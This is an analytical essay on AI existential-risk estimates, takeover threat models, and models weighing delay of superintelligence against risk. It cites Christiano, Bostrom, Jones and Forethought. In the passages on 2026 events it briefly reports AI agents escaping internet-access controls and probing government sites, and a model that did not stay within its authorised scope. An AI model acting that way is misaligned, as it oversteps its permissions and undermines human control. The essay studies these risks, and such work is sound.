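Cappelen and colleagues think the risk is at least 5%. They suppose that the first two layers together have at most an 80% chance of working, which leaves at least a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. An optimist who puts the overall risk below 5% must therefore believe that alignment or oversight has at least a 75% chance of success. Cappelen and colleagues consider that quite a strong belief. Belrose and Pope would readily accept it, so the argument mostly shows what optimists are committed to.

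The paper's case for doubting oversight depends heavily on its time frame of a few thousand years, over which small risks add up. If dangerous systems had a 0.1% chance each year of escaping control and destroying humanity, the total chance would be 86% over 2,000 years but 7% over 75 years. An estimate for this century should therefore put the chance that oversight works much higher than the paper does.

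Multiplying the probabilities gives the wrong overall risk if people forget that each one assumes the earlier layers have failed. Suppose someone gives each of four layers a 50% chance of working. If the layers fail independently, the overall risk is 6.25%. But suppose one hidden fact, such as how hard powerful AI is to restrain, gives all four layers either a 10% or a 90% chance of failing, and the two cases are equally likely. Each failure then makes the next one more likely, so the four chances of failure are 50%, 82%, 89% and 90%, and the overall risk is 33%.

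Averages can also hide how widely the possible levels of risk vary. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that means are misleading when the conditional probabilities are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is about 1.6%, and he thinks we probably live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

Suppose each layer's chance of failing is either 10% or 90%, but the layers no longer share a cause. There are 16 equally likely combinations. The overall risk is below 1% in 11 of them, but the average is 6.25%, mostly because of the one combination in which every layer is weak. Bates would draw attention to the 11. But someone who has to decide now, without knowing which combination is real, faces a 6.25% chance of catastrophe. The uneven spread is a good reason to fund research that would identify the real combination.

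The layers can also work against each other, because better oversight can make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine an AI in 2030 that could destroy a small city, but safety technology stops it. Because nothing happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, but they want safety researchers to prepare to use an accident to build support for a ban.

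Plan A doesn't count as a ban in this scheme, because a ban has to last for thousands of years and Plan A ends with superintelligence. A ten-year delay helps only by making alignment and oversight more likely to succeed. Anyone who multiplies the four numbers without adjusting the ones for alignment and oversight will conclude that the delay achieved nothing.

### Christiano's several answers

Different wordings can get very different numbers from the same person on the same day. In 2023 Paul Christiano gave his probabilities for several bad outcomes, which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out. They divide into outcomes that don't overlap:

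| Outcome | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| AI doesn't take over, but most people die anyway, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| Humanity ruins its future in some other way, for example with a permanent dystopia | 15% |
| None of these | 54% |

He puts the chance of AI takeover at 22%, the sum of the first two rows. He puts the chance that most people die at 20%, the sum of the first and third rows, and the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future at 46%, the sum of the first four. He also splits the 22% for takeover into 15% for a takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% for a takeover by the smarter systems that those AIs go on to build.

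In March 2023, *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* listed Christiano at 10–20%, between the philosopher Will MacAskill at 3% and Eli Lifland at 35%. About seven weeks later, *P(doom|AGI) is high* put him at about 50%. Each figure fits a number in his own breakdown, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean he had become far more worried.

The lines between outcomes are also open to dispute. One reader imagines an immortal dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years and then loses power. That future is neither good nor irreversibly ruined, so it doesn't fit the question.

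Christiano's figures for deaths and for a ruined future cover the ten years after someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Because that period doesn't end at a fixed date such as 2100, a person with early timelines and a person with late ones could both give 46% without adjusting for when they expect such AI.

All these estimates assume that people will try to reduce the risk. Christiano would raise his 15% estimate for a takeover by AI that people build to about 50% if nobody tried to avoid takeover. If that continued indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely. But he doubted that the idea of "no effort" was coherent, since companies would fix many problems just to make their products work.

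Part of the apparent strong disagreement between Christiano and someone who put the risk at over 95% without effective intervention arose because they were answering different questions. Christiano assumed that nobody tries to intervene, while the other person assumed that people try but don't do enough, which nearly implies that things go badly. They also disagreed on substance, since Christiano wasn't convinced that takeover is the strong default.

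He advised readers not to take the numbers too literally, because he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new.

### Whether governments should use the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody should base public policy on figures like these. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that there are no comparable past cases and no theory from which to calculate the probabilities. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand how much rarer larger impacts are. There is no equivalent for losing control of AI. The survival stories approach has the same problem, because someone has to guess all four inputs.

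Narayanan and Kapoor argue against relying on forecasters' track records, because a record built on ordinary events can't show whether someone exaggerates very small risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, but one of them never says less than 1%. Suppose the two forecast separate sets of events with a wide range of probabilities, and are scored with the logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. They would have to make about a hundred million forecasts before the better forecaster was 95% likely to have the better score. With another common scoring rule, it would take about a trillion.

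The numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the small difference in skill does. If both forecast the same events, and all of them had true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under the logarithmic rule. But nobody has a thousand cases that resemble the arrival of superintelligence, so this doesn't help with forecasts about AI. The example also concerns the difference between 1% and one in a million, so it is less relevant to Greenblatt's 45%, which, if wrong, would be a large error of some other kind.

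Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could change everything are more likely to go into AI research, and people who worry about catastrophes are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and turns out to be wrong, so an unsure forecaster has reason to pick the upper end of their range. For extinction, though, nobody would be left to apply the penalty, which gives forecasters a reason to go lower.

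Their political argument doesn't depend on any of this. They hold that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing models openly, it owes those companies an explanation, and "forecasters said 10%" isn't an explanation. They don't object to companies using such forecasts for their own decisions.

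The argument is persuasive against using a forecast to justify restrictions. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the risk, because a government that does nothing also relies on a guess, that the risk is low enough to leave alone. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict people. Most legal systems lean that way, but they also let regulators require evidence of safety before a company sells a drug or opens a nuclear plant.

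Governments can also choose policies that don't depend on an exact risk estimate. Requiring companies to report serious incidents is a small burden and makes sense whether the risk is 1% or 40%. A ten-year slowdown is a far larger burden, so whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk and how much the slowdown would reduce it. Greenblatt's revision from 7% to 19% shows how unstable estimates of that reduction are, though Plan A is much safer in both versions.

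### Dates depend on the path too

Timelines, like risk estimates, can depend on the path taken. The AI Futures Project's 2026 forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, so they apply to only one kind of path. In the project's *AI 2040*, decisive action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, even though the technology is equally hard to build in both cases.

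The 2040 date is a recommendation. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo stresses that Plan A is a proposal, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the Plan A researchers think people can slow the development of superintelligence but can't prevent it altogether.

This is another reason early dates and high risk estimates might go together in surveys. Suppose two people both think superintelligence has a 75% chance of arriving by 2035 in a race and a 5% chance under an agreement, and both accept Greenblatt's newer risk figures of 45% and 19%.

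| | Expects a race (80% likely) | Thinks a race and an agreement equally likely |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of superintelligence by 2035 | 61% | 40% |
| Overall risk | 40% | 32% |

The two people disagree only about politics, yet the one with the earlier timeline gives the higher risk. A researcher might wrongly conclude from their answers that one of them thinks AI is easier to build, or that both think early AI is harder to align. Surveys could detect the political disagreement by asking how likely each path is, and for a date and a risk on each.

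### Which path the world is on

Events in 2026 give some evidence about the path, but it is mixed. AI companies have shown that they will sometimes pause. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

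OpenAI stopped again in late September, after an agent in a training run got past controls on its internet access. It said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever these involved tools. Training would resume only once the company was confident in its additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (Associated Press, September 2026). OpenAI also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

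The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have also called for restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman agreed with the general idea and promised that OpenAI would match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, although Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, September 2026).

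These steps fall far short of Plan A. A ten-year delay is about 260 times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in August, and a company that pauses alone may only lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop if its safeguards were inadequate and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026). OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, two days after classing it as its first model to reach the company's highest level of cyber danger.

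On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. NDTV Profit noted in *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (September 2026) that the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The same day, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, October 2026).

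The accord could make an enforceable agreement more likely by getting companies used to auditors, or less likely by letting politicians say they have already dealt with the problem. The news more relevant to Plan A came four days earlier, when the US announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence. The next exchange is due by November. These are only talks so far, but the scenario in *AI 2040* doesn't require a US–China agreement until 2029.

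Suppose a forecaster gave Plan A a 10% chance before these events and Plan D the other 90%. With Greenblatt's newer figures, the overall risk was about 42%. If the forecaster thinks the year's diplomacy and pauses were one and a half times as likely in a world heading for Plan A as in one heading for Plan D, Plan A's chance rises to 14% and the overall risk falls to 41%. But the companies paused because their agents had escaped control, which is also evidence about how dangerous Plan D is. If that raises the risk under Plan D from 45% to 48%, the overall risk is 44%. The overall figure has moved by less than two points, even though the forecaster is now more hopeful about politics and more worried about the technology.

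## Models that weigh delay against risk

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) distinguishes state risks from step risks. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, the chance of a nuclear war builds up while countries keep nuclear weapons. A *step risk* comes from a single event, such as the launch of the first superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence gives alignment researchers more time to lower the step risk, but it also prolongs exposure to state risks that an aligned superintelligence could remove.

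McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. He uses Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* to put total state risk at about 0.003% a year. On these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

The risks from other new technologies weaken the case for delaying AI. Ord's figures imply a risk of about 8% this century from engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, nearly as much as his 10% for AI. Superintelligence could help people through those dangers if it came first, but if it came last, humanity would have to survive them without its help and then still face the risk from AI. Spread evenly over the century, however, 8% is less than a tenth of a percentage point a year, so waiting is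 still better on McAleese's figures. He would rather slow down all the dangerous technologies and speed up the protective ones.

A commenter doubted that the risk would fall in a straight line, since getting from 50% to 49% is probably easier than getting from 2% to 1%. McAleese replied that he had expected a growing number of researchers to offset the diminishing returns, and he added a version in which the risk falls by a constant proportion. With a straight-line decline, the risk reaches zero after 50 years. If it instead falls by 2% of its current level each year, it drops at the same pace at first but is still about 18% after 50 years.

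### How long to wait

Suppose that AI risk starts at *r*₀ and falls at a rate of *k* a year, while all other risks to humanity's survival run at *h* a year until superintelligence arrives and ends them. If people launch it after *t* years, then

**chance of survival = e^(−*ht*) × (1 − *r*₀e^(−*kt*))**

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Write *r* for the AI risk at the time of launch. Waiting slightly longer lowers it at a rate of *kr*, but other dangers use up the chance of success at a rate of *h*(1 − *r*). The best moment comes when the two are equal, which happens when

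***r* = *h* / (*h* + *k*)**

The table starts from an AI risk of 20% and sets the other risks at 0.2% a year.

| Rate at which AI risk falls | Best wait | AI risk at launch | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% a year | None | 20% | 80% |
| 1% a year | 18 years | 16.7% | 80.3% |
| 5% a year | 33 years | 3.8% | 90% |
| 20% a year | 15 years | 1% | 96% |

The initial risk is the same in every row, but the benefit of delay ranges from nothing to 16 points. If safety progress is 1% a year, waiting 18 years gains only a third of a point. Below about 0.8% a year, waiting does more harm than good. The best waiting time is longest at middling rates, because fast progress reduces the risk sooner and slow progress isn't worth waiting for. So two people who both put the risk at 20% can disagree about whether to delay if they expect different rates of safety progress.

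Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, uses the same assumptions. If AI risk falls by 10% a year and other risks stay at 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is when AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder also points out that if the other risks never fall below some fixed level, humanity should always launch eventually, however dangerous AI remains, because waiting forever makes extinction certain. This conclusion assumes that people can't keep reducing the other risks without AGI.

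A government that cares mainly about its own survival would accept more danger. If it thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a nuclear war, then under the same rule it would launch once the AI risk fell to about 9%. Binder infers that publishing a safety technique could backfire, by lowering the risk enough to tempt such a government but not enough to make launching wise for humanity. Publishing would backfire only if someone more careful would otherwise have launched first. Without a more careful actor, the government would launch anyway once the risk fell to 9%.

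### Bostrom's patients

The calculations so far consider only whether humanity survives. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, estimates how many years people now alive can expect to live. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure most of what kills them. He therefore compares developing it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease could have now, later or never, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

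His first model offers a choice between launching immediately and never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly chance of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as

**(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40**

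so it does so at any risk below 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while the risk falls. The table gives the wait that maximises life expectancy, for several levels of initial risk.

| Fall in AI risk each year | 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
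| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2 years |

(Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years for the 95% case in the first row, but a reader recalculated it as 31.4, which is what his assumptions imply.)

The waits are short because the ordinary death rate replaces *h*. With 40 years left on average, 2.5% of people die each year, more than twelve times the 0.2% in the earlier example. When the risk of killing everyone falls by 10% a year, Bostrom's assumptions favour launching once it is down to about 19%, because everyone would otherwise die of ordinary causes.

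He tries several refinements, each added to the ones before.

| Version | Risk 20%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 10% a year | Risk 50%, falling 1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| People value each later year 3% less | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life is twice as good afterwards | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

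Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years are far away, while the danger of a failed launch is close. A better life after launch favours launching sooner. The right-hand column is the least stable, and slow progress on a serious risk is what many pessimists expect.

In a fuller version of the model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system and use it in their work. Bostrom assumes that the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% a year for the next year, and more slowly after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years.

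If people could also choose when AGI arrives, their best choice under the same model would be to build it at once and still pause for 1.3 years. Launching five years sooner raises the risk at launch from 20% to 26%, but about 12% of people now alive would otherwise die in those five years. Bostrom summarizes this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like OpenAI's case for short timelines, it puts speed first and relies on a later pause that might never happen.

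In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but researchers test it repeatedly, and a system with a 30% risk fails each test 30% of the time. People then do better to let the results determine when to launch than to fix a date in advance. The more often a system passes, the sooner it launches. In the five-year case, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20% to 17%. Testing helps only if whoever is in charge will act on a bad result.

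The best launch date also differs from person to person. On Bostrom's simplest assumptions, with the risk falling by 10% a year, someone who expects to live ten more years would want to launch once the risk fell to 48%, while someone who expects to live sixty more would wait until it fell to 13%. He argues that giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date, since people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. Better medicine would favour a later one. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, he thinks it might make sense to wait fifty years.

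### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), as Bostrom summarises it, the economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same risk of extinction every year. Waiting doesn't make this AI any safer. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer.

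A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people keep the income they have reached if they stop it. Running AI for one more year is worth the risk as long as people value a year of life at less than ten times a year's income. If they now value it at six times, they gain by continuing for another year.

| When income doubles, the value of an extra dollar | AI runs for | Total risk of extinction | Final income |
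| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves | 40 years | 33% | 55 times today's |
| Falls to a quarter | 4.5 years | 4% | 1.6 times today's |

In both rows, people grow more cautious as they get richer, because extra income benefits them less while they have just as much life to lose. Their caution grows much faster in the second row. Economists can't measure this rate precisely enough to settle whether a one-in-three chance of extinction is acceptable.

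Jones had used the same mechanism in *Life and Growth* (2016), where he argued that rich societies may do best to hold back growth or redirect research towards saving lives. Leopold Aschenbrenner drew a more hopeful conclusion from it in 2020. He argued that humanity can already build doomsday technologies but isn't yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could therefore shorten the dangerous period, even if it adds to the risk at first.

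Jones's planner accepts far more total risk if AI also lowers death rates. Extra wealth is worth much less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life are more comparable to the years being risked. Bostrom's limits are so high for the same reason.

### Whose lives count

The choice of whose interests to include can matter more than any of Bostrom's refinements. In the table, AI risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, and only the goal changes.

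| Goal | Best wait | AI risk at launch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest life expectancy for people now alive | 8 months | 19% |
| The same, but they give up 10% of it for future generations | 11 years | 6% |
| Best chance that humanity survives, with other risks at 0.2% a year | 22.5 years | 2% |

A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated what the middle row would mean for people now alive. Their average life expectancy would be about 1,000 years, down from 1,120, and about a quarter of them would die before the launch. If people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case the commenter examined.

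Bostrom recognises that the case for delay depends on whether only present people count. In 2003 he argued that if all possible future people count, reducing existential risk can justify even a very long delay. His 2014 book noted that counting only present people favours speed, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*. He thinks counting only present people deserves some weight alongside other moral views, but doesn't endorse it as a complete one.

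Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objects that the model is wrong even about what people alive today want. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a count of life-years leaves these wishes out. Bostrom answers that concern for children favours waiting, concern for ageing parents favours moving faster, and the two may roughly cancel out. This does not address the wish for humanity to continue, which he says belongs in a separate analysis that he has put off.

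Another critic argues that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked humanity's future for a slim chance of immortality. The critic also cites nuclear waste and climate policy as evidence that governments do care about people who aren't born yet. Bostrom replies that governments spend much less on these than on their current citizens, and leave large debts to later generations. He is right about the spending, but one can care less about future people without being indifferent to extinction. In the table, a fairly small concern for future people lengthens the delay from eight months to eleven years.

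A sharper objection starts from a footnote in the paper, where Bostrom writes that his risk figure could also stand for the share of people who die at launch. Under his first model, a 96% chance that everyone dies is then as good as the certain death of 96% of people, if the survivors live 1,400 years either way. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing should prefer it to the first, because it guarantees survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replies that the model shows only what happens to life expectancy and doesn't make any risk "acceptable". He adds that killing a random part of the population may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, even if the numbers are the same.

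Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he opens by claiming that surgery is the right analogy, without a similar hedge, and readers are likely to remember that claim.

Even someone who counts only present people could challenge some of the model's assumptions. It assumes that everyone gets the 1,400 years. If only a tenth of people received the treatment and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch would drop from 97% to 77%. If only 3,000 billionaires received it, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. The model also leaves out futures worse than death, such as one in which a few people use an obedient AI to dominate everyone else.

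Several commenters said that Bostrom had neglected other ways to save the same lives, including longevity research and cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. He agrees that progress on either would justify a longer wait, but notes that hardly anyone signs up for cryonics and that longevity research has been slow. AI weaker than superintelligence might speed up that research, which he considers another reason to pause late.

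### What happens during a pause

All these models assume that people can choose when AI arrives, and most assume that AI gets safer while they wait. But people might not use a real pause to make AI safer. Suppose that governments impose a five-year pause in the earlier example, where the AI risk is 20% and other risks are 0.2% a year.

| | AI risk afterwards | Chance of survival |
| --- | --- | --- |
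| No pause | 20% | 80% |
| AI risk falls by 5% a year | 15.6% | 83.6% |
| AI risk falls by 0.5% a year | 19.5% | 79.7% |
| AI risk falls by 5% a year, but the pause itself adds 5 points | 20.6% | 78.6% |

In the third row, researchers barely use the time, so the pause does slightly more harm than good. The fourth row covers side effects. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause could backfire. It could build up a compute overhang, or give the lead to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. A national security exemption could move the work into military projects with less oversight. A pause that came too early could also make people unwilling to accept a later pause that would do more good.

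One commenter replies that most of these describe a pause that fails, and that a proper pause would also stop progress on chips and algorithms. Bostrom also fears that enforcement would push the world towards totalitarianism. The commenter answers that governments already control nuclear material without this happening, and that large data centres are no harder to control. These are fair points about a well-designed agreement, but they don't help a government that can get only one with gaps. For that government, a pause that adds more than about 3.6 points to the AI risk cancels the benefit in the second row.

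Bostrom worries least about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on safety work, because it ends when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, and AI companies' pauses in 2026 mostly lasted weeks. A government moratorium could last longer, and an international ban longer still, but he fears that either might become permanent. The commenter would lift a pause only after a consensus that AI was safe or that the risk was worth taking.

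In Bostrom's simple model, if the best delay is three years now, the remaining wait will be shorter a year later because the risk will have fallen. The best delay would still be three years only if that year had brought no progress. Bostrom does see how people might keep postponing indefinitely, though. Those in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and when those decades are over, their successors may feel the same.

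## Planning when both the date and the risk are uncertain

Few people can do much to change when superintelligence arrives, but researchers, charities and government departments still have to decide which arrival dates to prepare for, because a plan that works if AGI comes in 2028 may be useless if it comes in 2045.

### Probability times leverage

*Leverage* is the expected good that a given effort does if a particular timeline turns out to be the true one. The next dollar or hour should go to the scenario with the highest

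**probability of the scenario × leverage within it**

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on reducing the risk of AI takeover. The numbers here are invented.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Risk removed if AGI arrives then | Expected risk removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before 2030 | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.10 points |
| In the 2030s | 45% | 0.2 points | 0.09 points |
| In 2040 or later | 35% | 0.1 points | 0.035 points |

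The foundation should prepare for transformative AI to arrive before 2030, although arrival in the 2030s is more than twice as likely. It might have more impact in the early scenario because few others are preparing for it, so some of the best projects still lack money.

This ranking holds only for the next $10 million. As the best early projects become fully funded, leverage in that scenario falls. Once another $10 million would remove less than 0.45 points of risk there, the 2030s become the better choice. A large funder following the rule will therefore usually spread its money over several scenarios, while a small funder can reasonably put all its money into one.

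### Older arguments about early work

In 2014 most people who thought about AI risk expected to have decades to prepare. In a paper for the Global Priorities Project, Toby Ord cited a survey of 174 experts that gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI. He asked which kinds of work should come first.

Ord argued that it is hard to tell far in advance which work will matter. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find out later that a different danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while an early hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work. So he wanted the field to spend about a decade growing, training people and checking its direction, and then shift towards direct research.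 He made a partial exception for research with many stages that must be done in sequence, which may need an early start.

Ord's argument from nearsightedness is a reason to delay direct work, so it doesn't support concentrating on early scenarios. It also applies only if there will be time to do that work later. The decade he discussed ended in 2024, so even on his original schedule the shift to direct research should have begun.

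Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, starts from the same nearsightedness but argues for prioritising early scenarios. People have a better idea of what would help if AI comes soon, so work they do today for that case is more likely to be relevant. He also argues that many people will get the chance to prepare for AI that arrives in fifty years, but only people working now can prepare for AI that arrives in ten. The early problem will therefore receive less work in total and, because returns diminish, each extra year of work on it should do more good.

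To estimate how much more, he compares arrival within 20 years with arrival 20 to 70 years away. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he assumes that each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. One more unit of work then adds a chance proportional to 1 divided by the total. The value of work on early arrival, relative to work on late arrival, is

**(early probability ÷ late probability) × (early relevance ÷ late relevance) × (late total work ÷ early total work)**

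Cotton-Barratt's colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave him estimates of each ratio. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By these estimates, work aimed at early arrival was about three times as valuable as work aimed at later arrival, even though the researchers thought early arrival was less than a quarter as likely.

That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that work on each problem keeps attracting more work. Raising the total done so far by 1% then keeps it 1% higher permanently, and a 1% increase takes less work on whichever problem has had less. His colleagues' median estimate was that the late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one, so the ratio became 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this assumption, work aimed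 at late arrival is about 1.5 times as valuable as work aimed at early arrival.

Cotton-Barratt expects the truth to lie somewhere between the two. But the individual estimates varied so much that the first formula gives 0.12 with the lowest answer for each ratio and 153 with the highest. No one person gave all the extreme answers, but switching from one colleague's numbers to another's could still reverse the conclusion. He says only that neither kind of work seems better by several orders of magnitude, and that the field may have been neglecting early arrival. He suspects that people avoided working on it partly because they hate looking silly, since someone who gives early arrival a 1% chance and prepares for it for twenty years will probably seem to have wasted the time.

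Early arrival now looks more likely. Ord's current median is 2038, which makes arrival by 2035 roughly as likely as arrival in the fifty years after that, so the first ratio would be about 1 instead of 0.22. But far more people now work on early scenarios, so the ten-to-one difference in total work has probably shrunk. If it is now two to one and the relevance ratio is still 1.5, early work is again three times as valuable. A forecaster who updated the probability but not the estimate of neglect would calculate that early work is fifteen times as valuable.

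### Forethought's three scenarios

In Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill question the common view that people should concentrate on early scenarios because these are more dangerous and more neglected. They compare three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
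| Likely leader | A current US company | Probably the US, perhaps through a new company or a government project | The US or China, about equally likely |
| World beforehand | Much like today's | Used to AI after a decade of wide adoption | Deeply dependent on AI |
| Takeoff | Fast and mostly driven by software | Slower | Slower still, perhaps with time to put human-level AI to work on safety |

Different projects suit different timelines. Detailed plans that use existing safety techniques are most useful if AI research is automated by 2027. Talking to school students, supporting candidates for junior political office and building an AI safety field in China all take longer to produce results. Funders can make money by investing in today's leading AI companies if transformative AI comes soon, but if it comes later, those companies have more time to crash or fall behind.

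Taylor and MacAskill separate preventing AI takeover from improving the future if there is no takeover, for example by making it harder for a few people to seize power with AI's help. They treat the expected value of the future as

**chance of avoiding takeover × value of the future if people avoid it**

Reducing the risk of AI takeover makes it more valuable to improve the future, and vice versa. Cutting takeover risk achieves less if a dictator will probably rule afterwards, and improving human government achieves less if AI will probably take control anyway.

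They then estimate the second factor for each date. Each probability in the table assumes no takeover and that the conditions in the rows above it hold. The last row uses a scale from 0 (the value of the future after a takeover) to 1 (the value of the best achievable future).

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No tiny group controls nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
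| No other major catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power have good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| They reflect and bargain well | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Value of the future | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

(Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 actually multiply to 0.16, which doesn't change the order of her three dates.)

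Taylor and MacAskill both think the future would be best if AI research is automated around 2035. Compared with automation in 2027, that future is worth 29% more on Taylor's estimates and 54% more on MacAskill's. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it in the 2027 scenario by about 1.3 points on Taylor's estimates or 1.5 on MacAskill's. This comparison ignores how likely each scenario is. Someone who thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely, and who could cut its risk by one point, should concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut the risk there by more than about 2.6 points on Taylor's estimates or 3.1 on MacAskill's.

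Taylor's reasoning about power shows why the future doesn't simply improve with time. For 2027 she gives the US an 85% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a 22% chance that a coup then puts a tiny group in charge. She gives China a 10% chance of such an advantage, with a 50% chance that power ends up equally concentrated. The total risk is

**0.85 × 22% + 0.10 × 50% ≈ 24%**

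By 2035 the world is better prepared and a US coup is less likely, but China's chance of a decisive advantage has tripled. The total risk falls only to about 20%.

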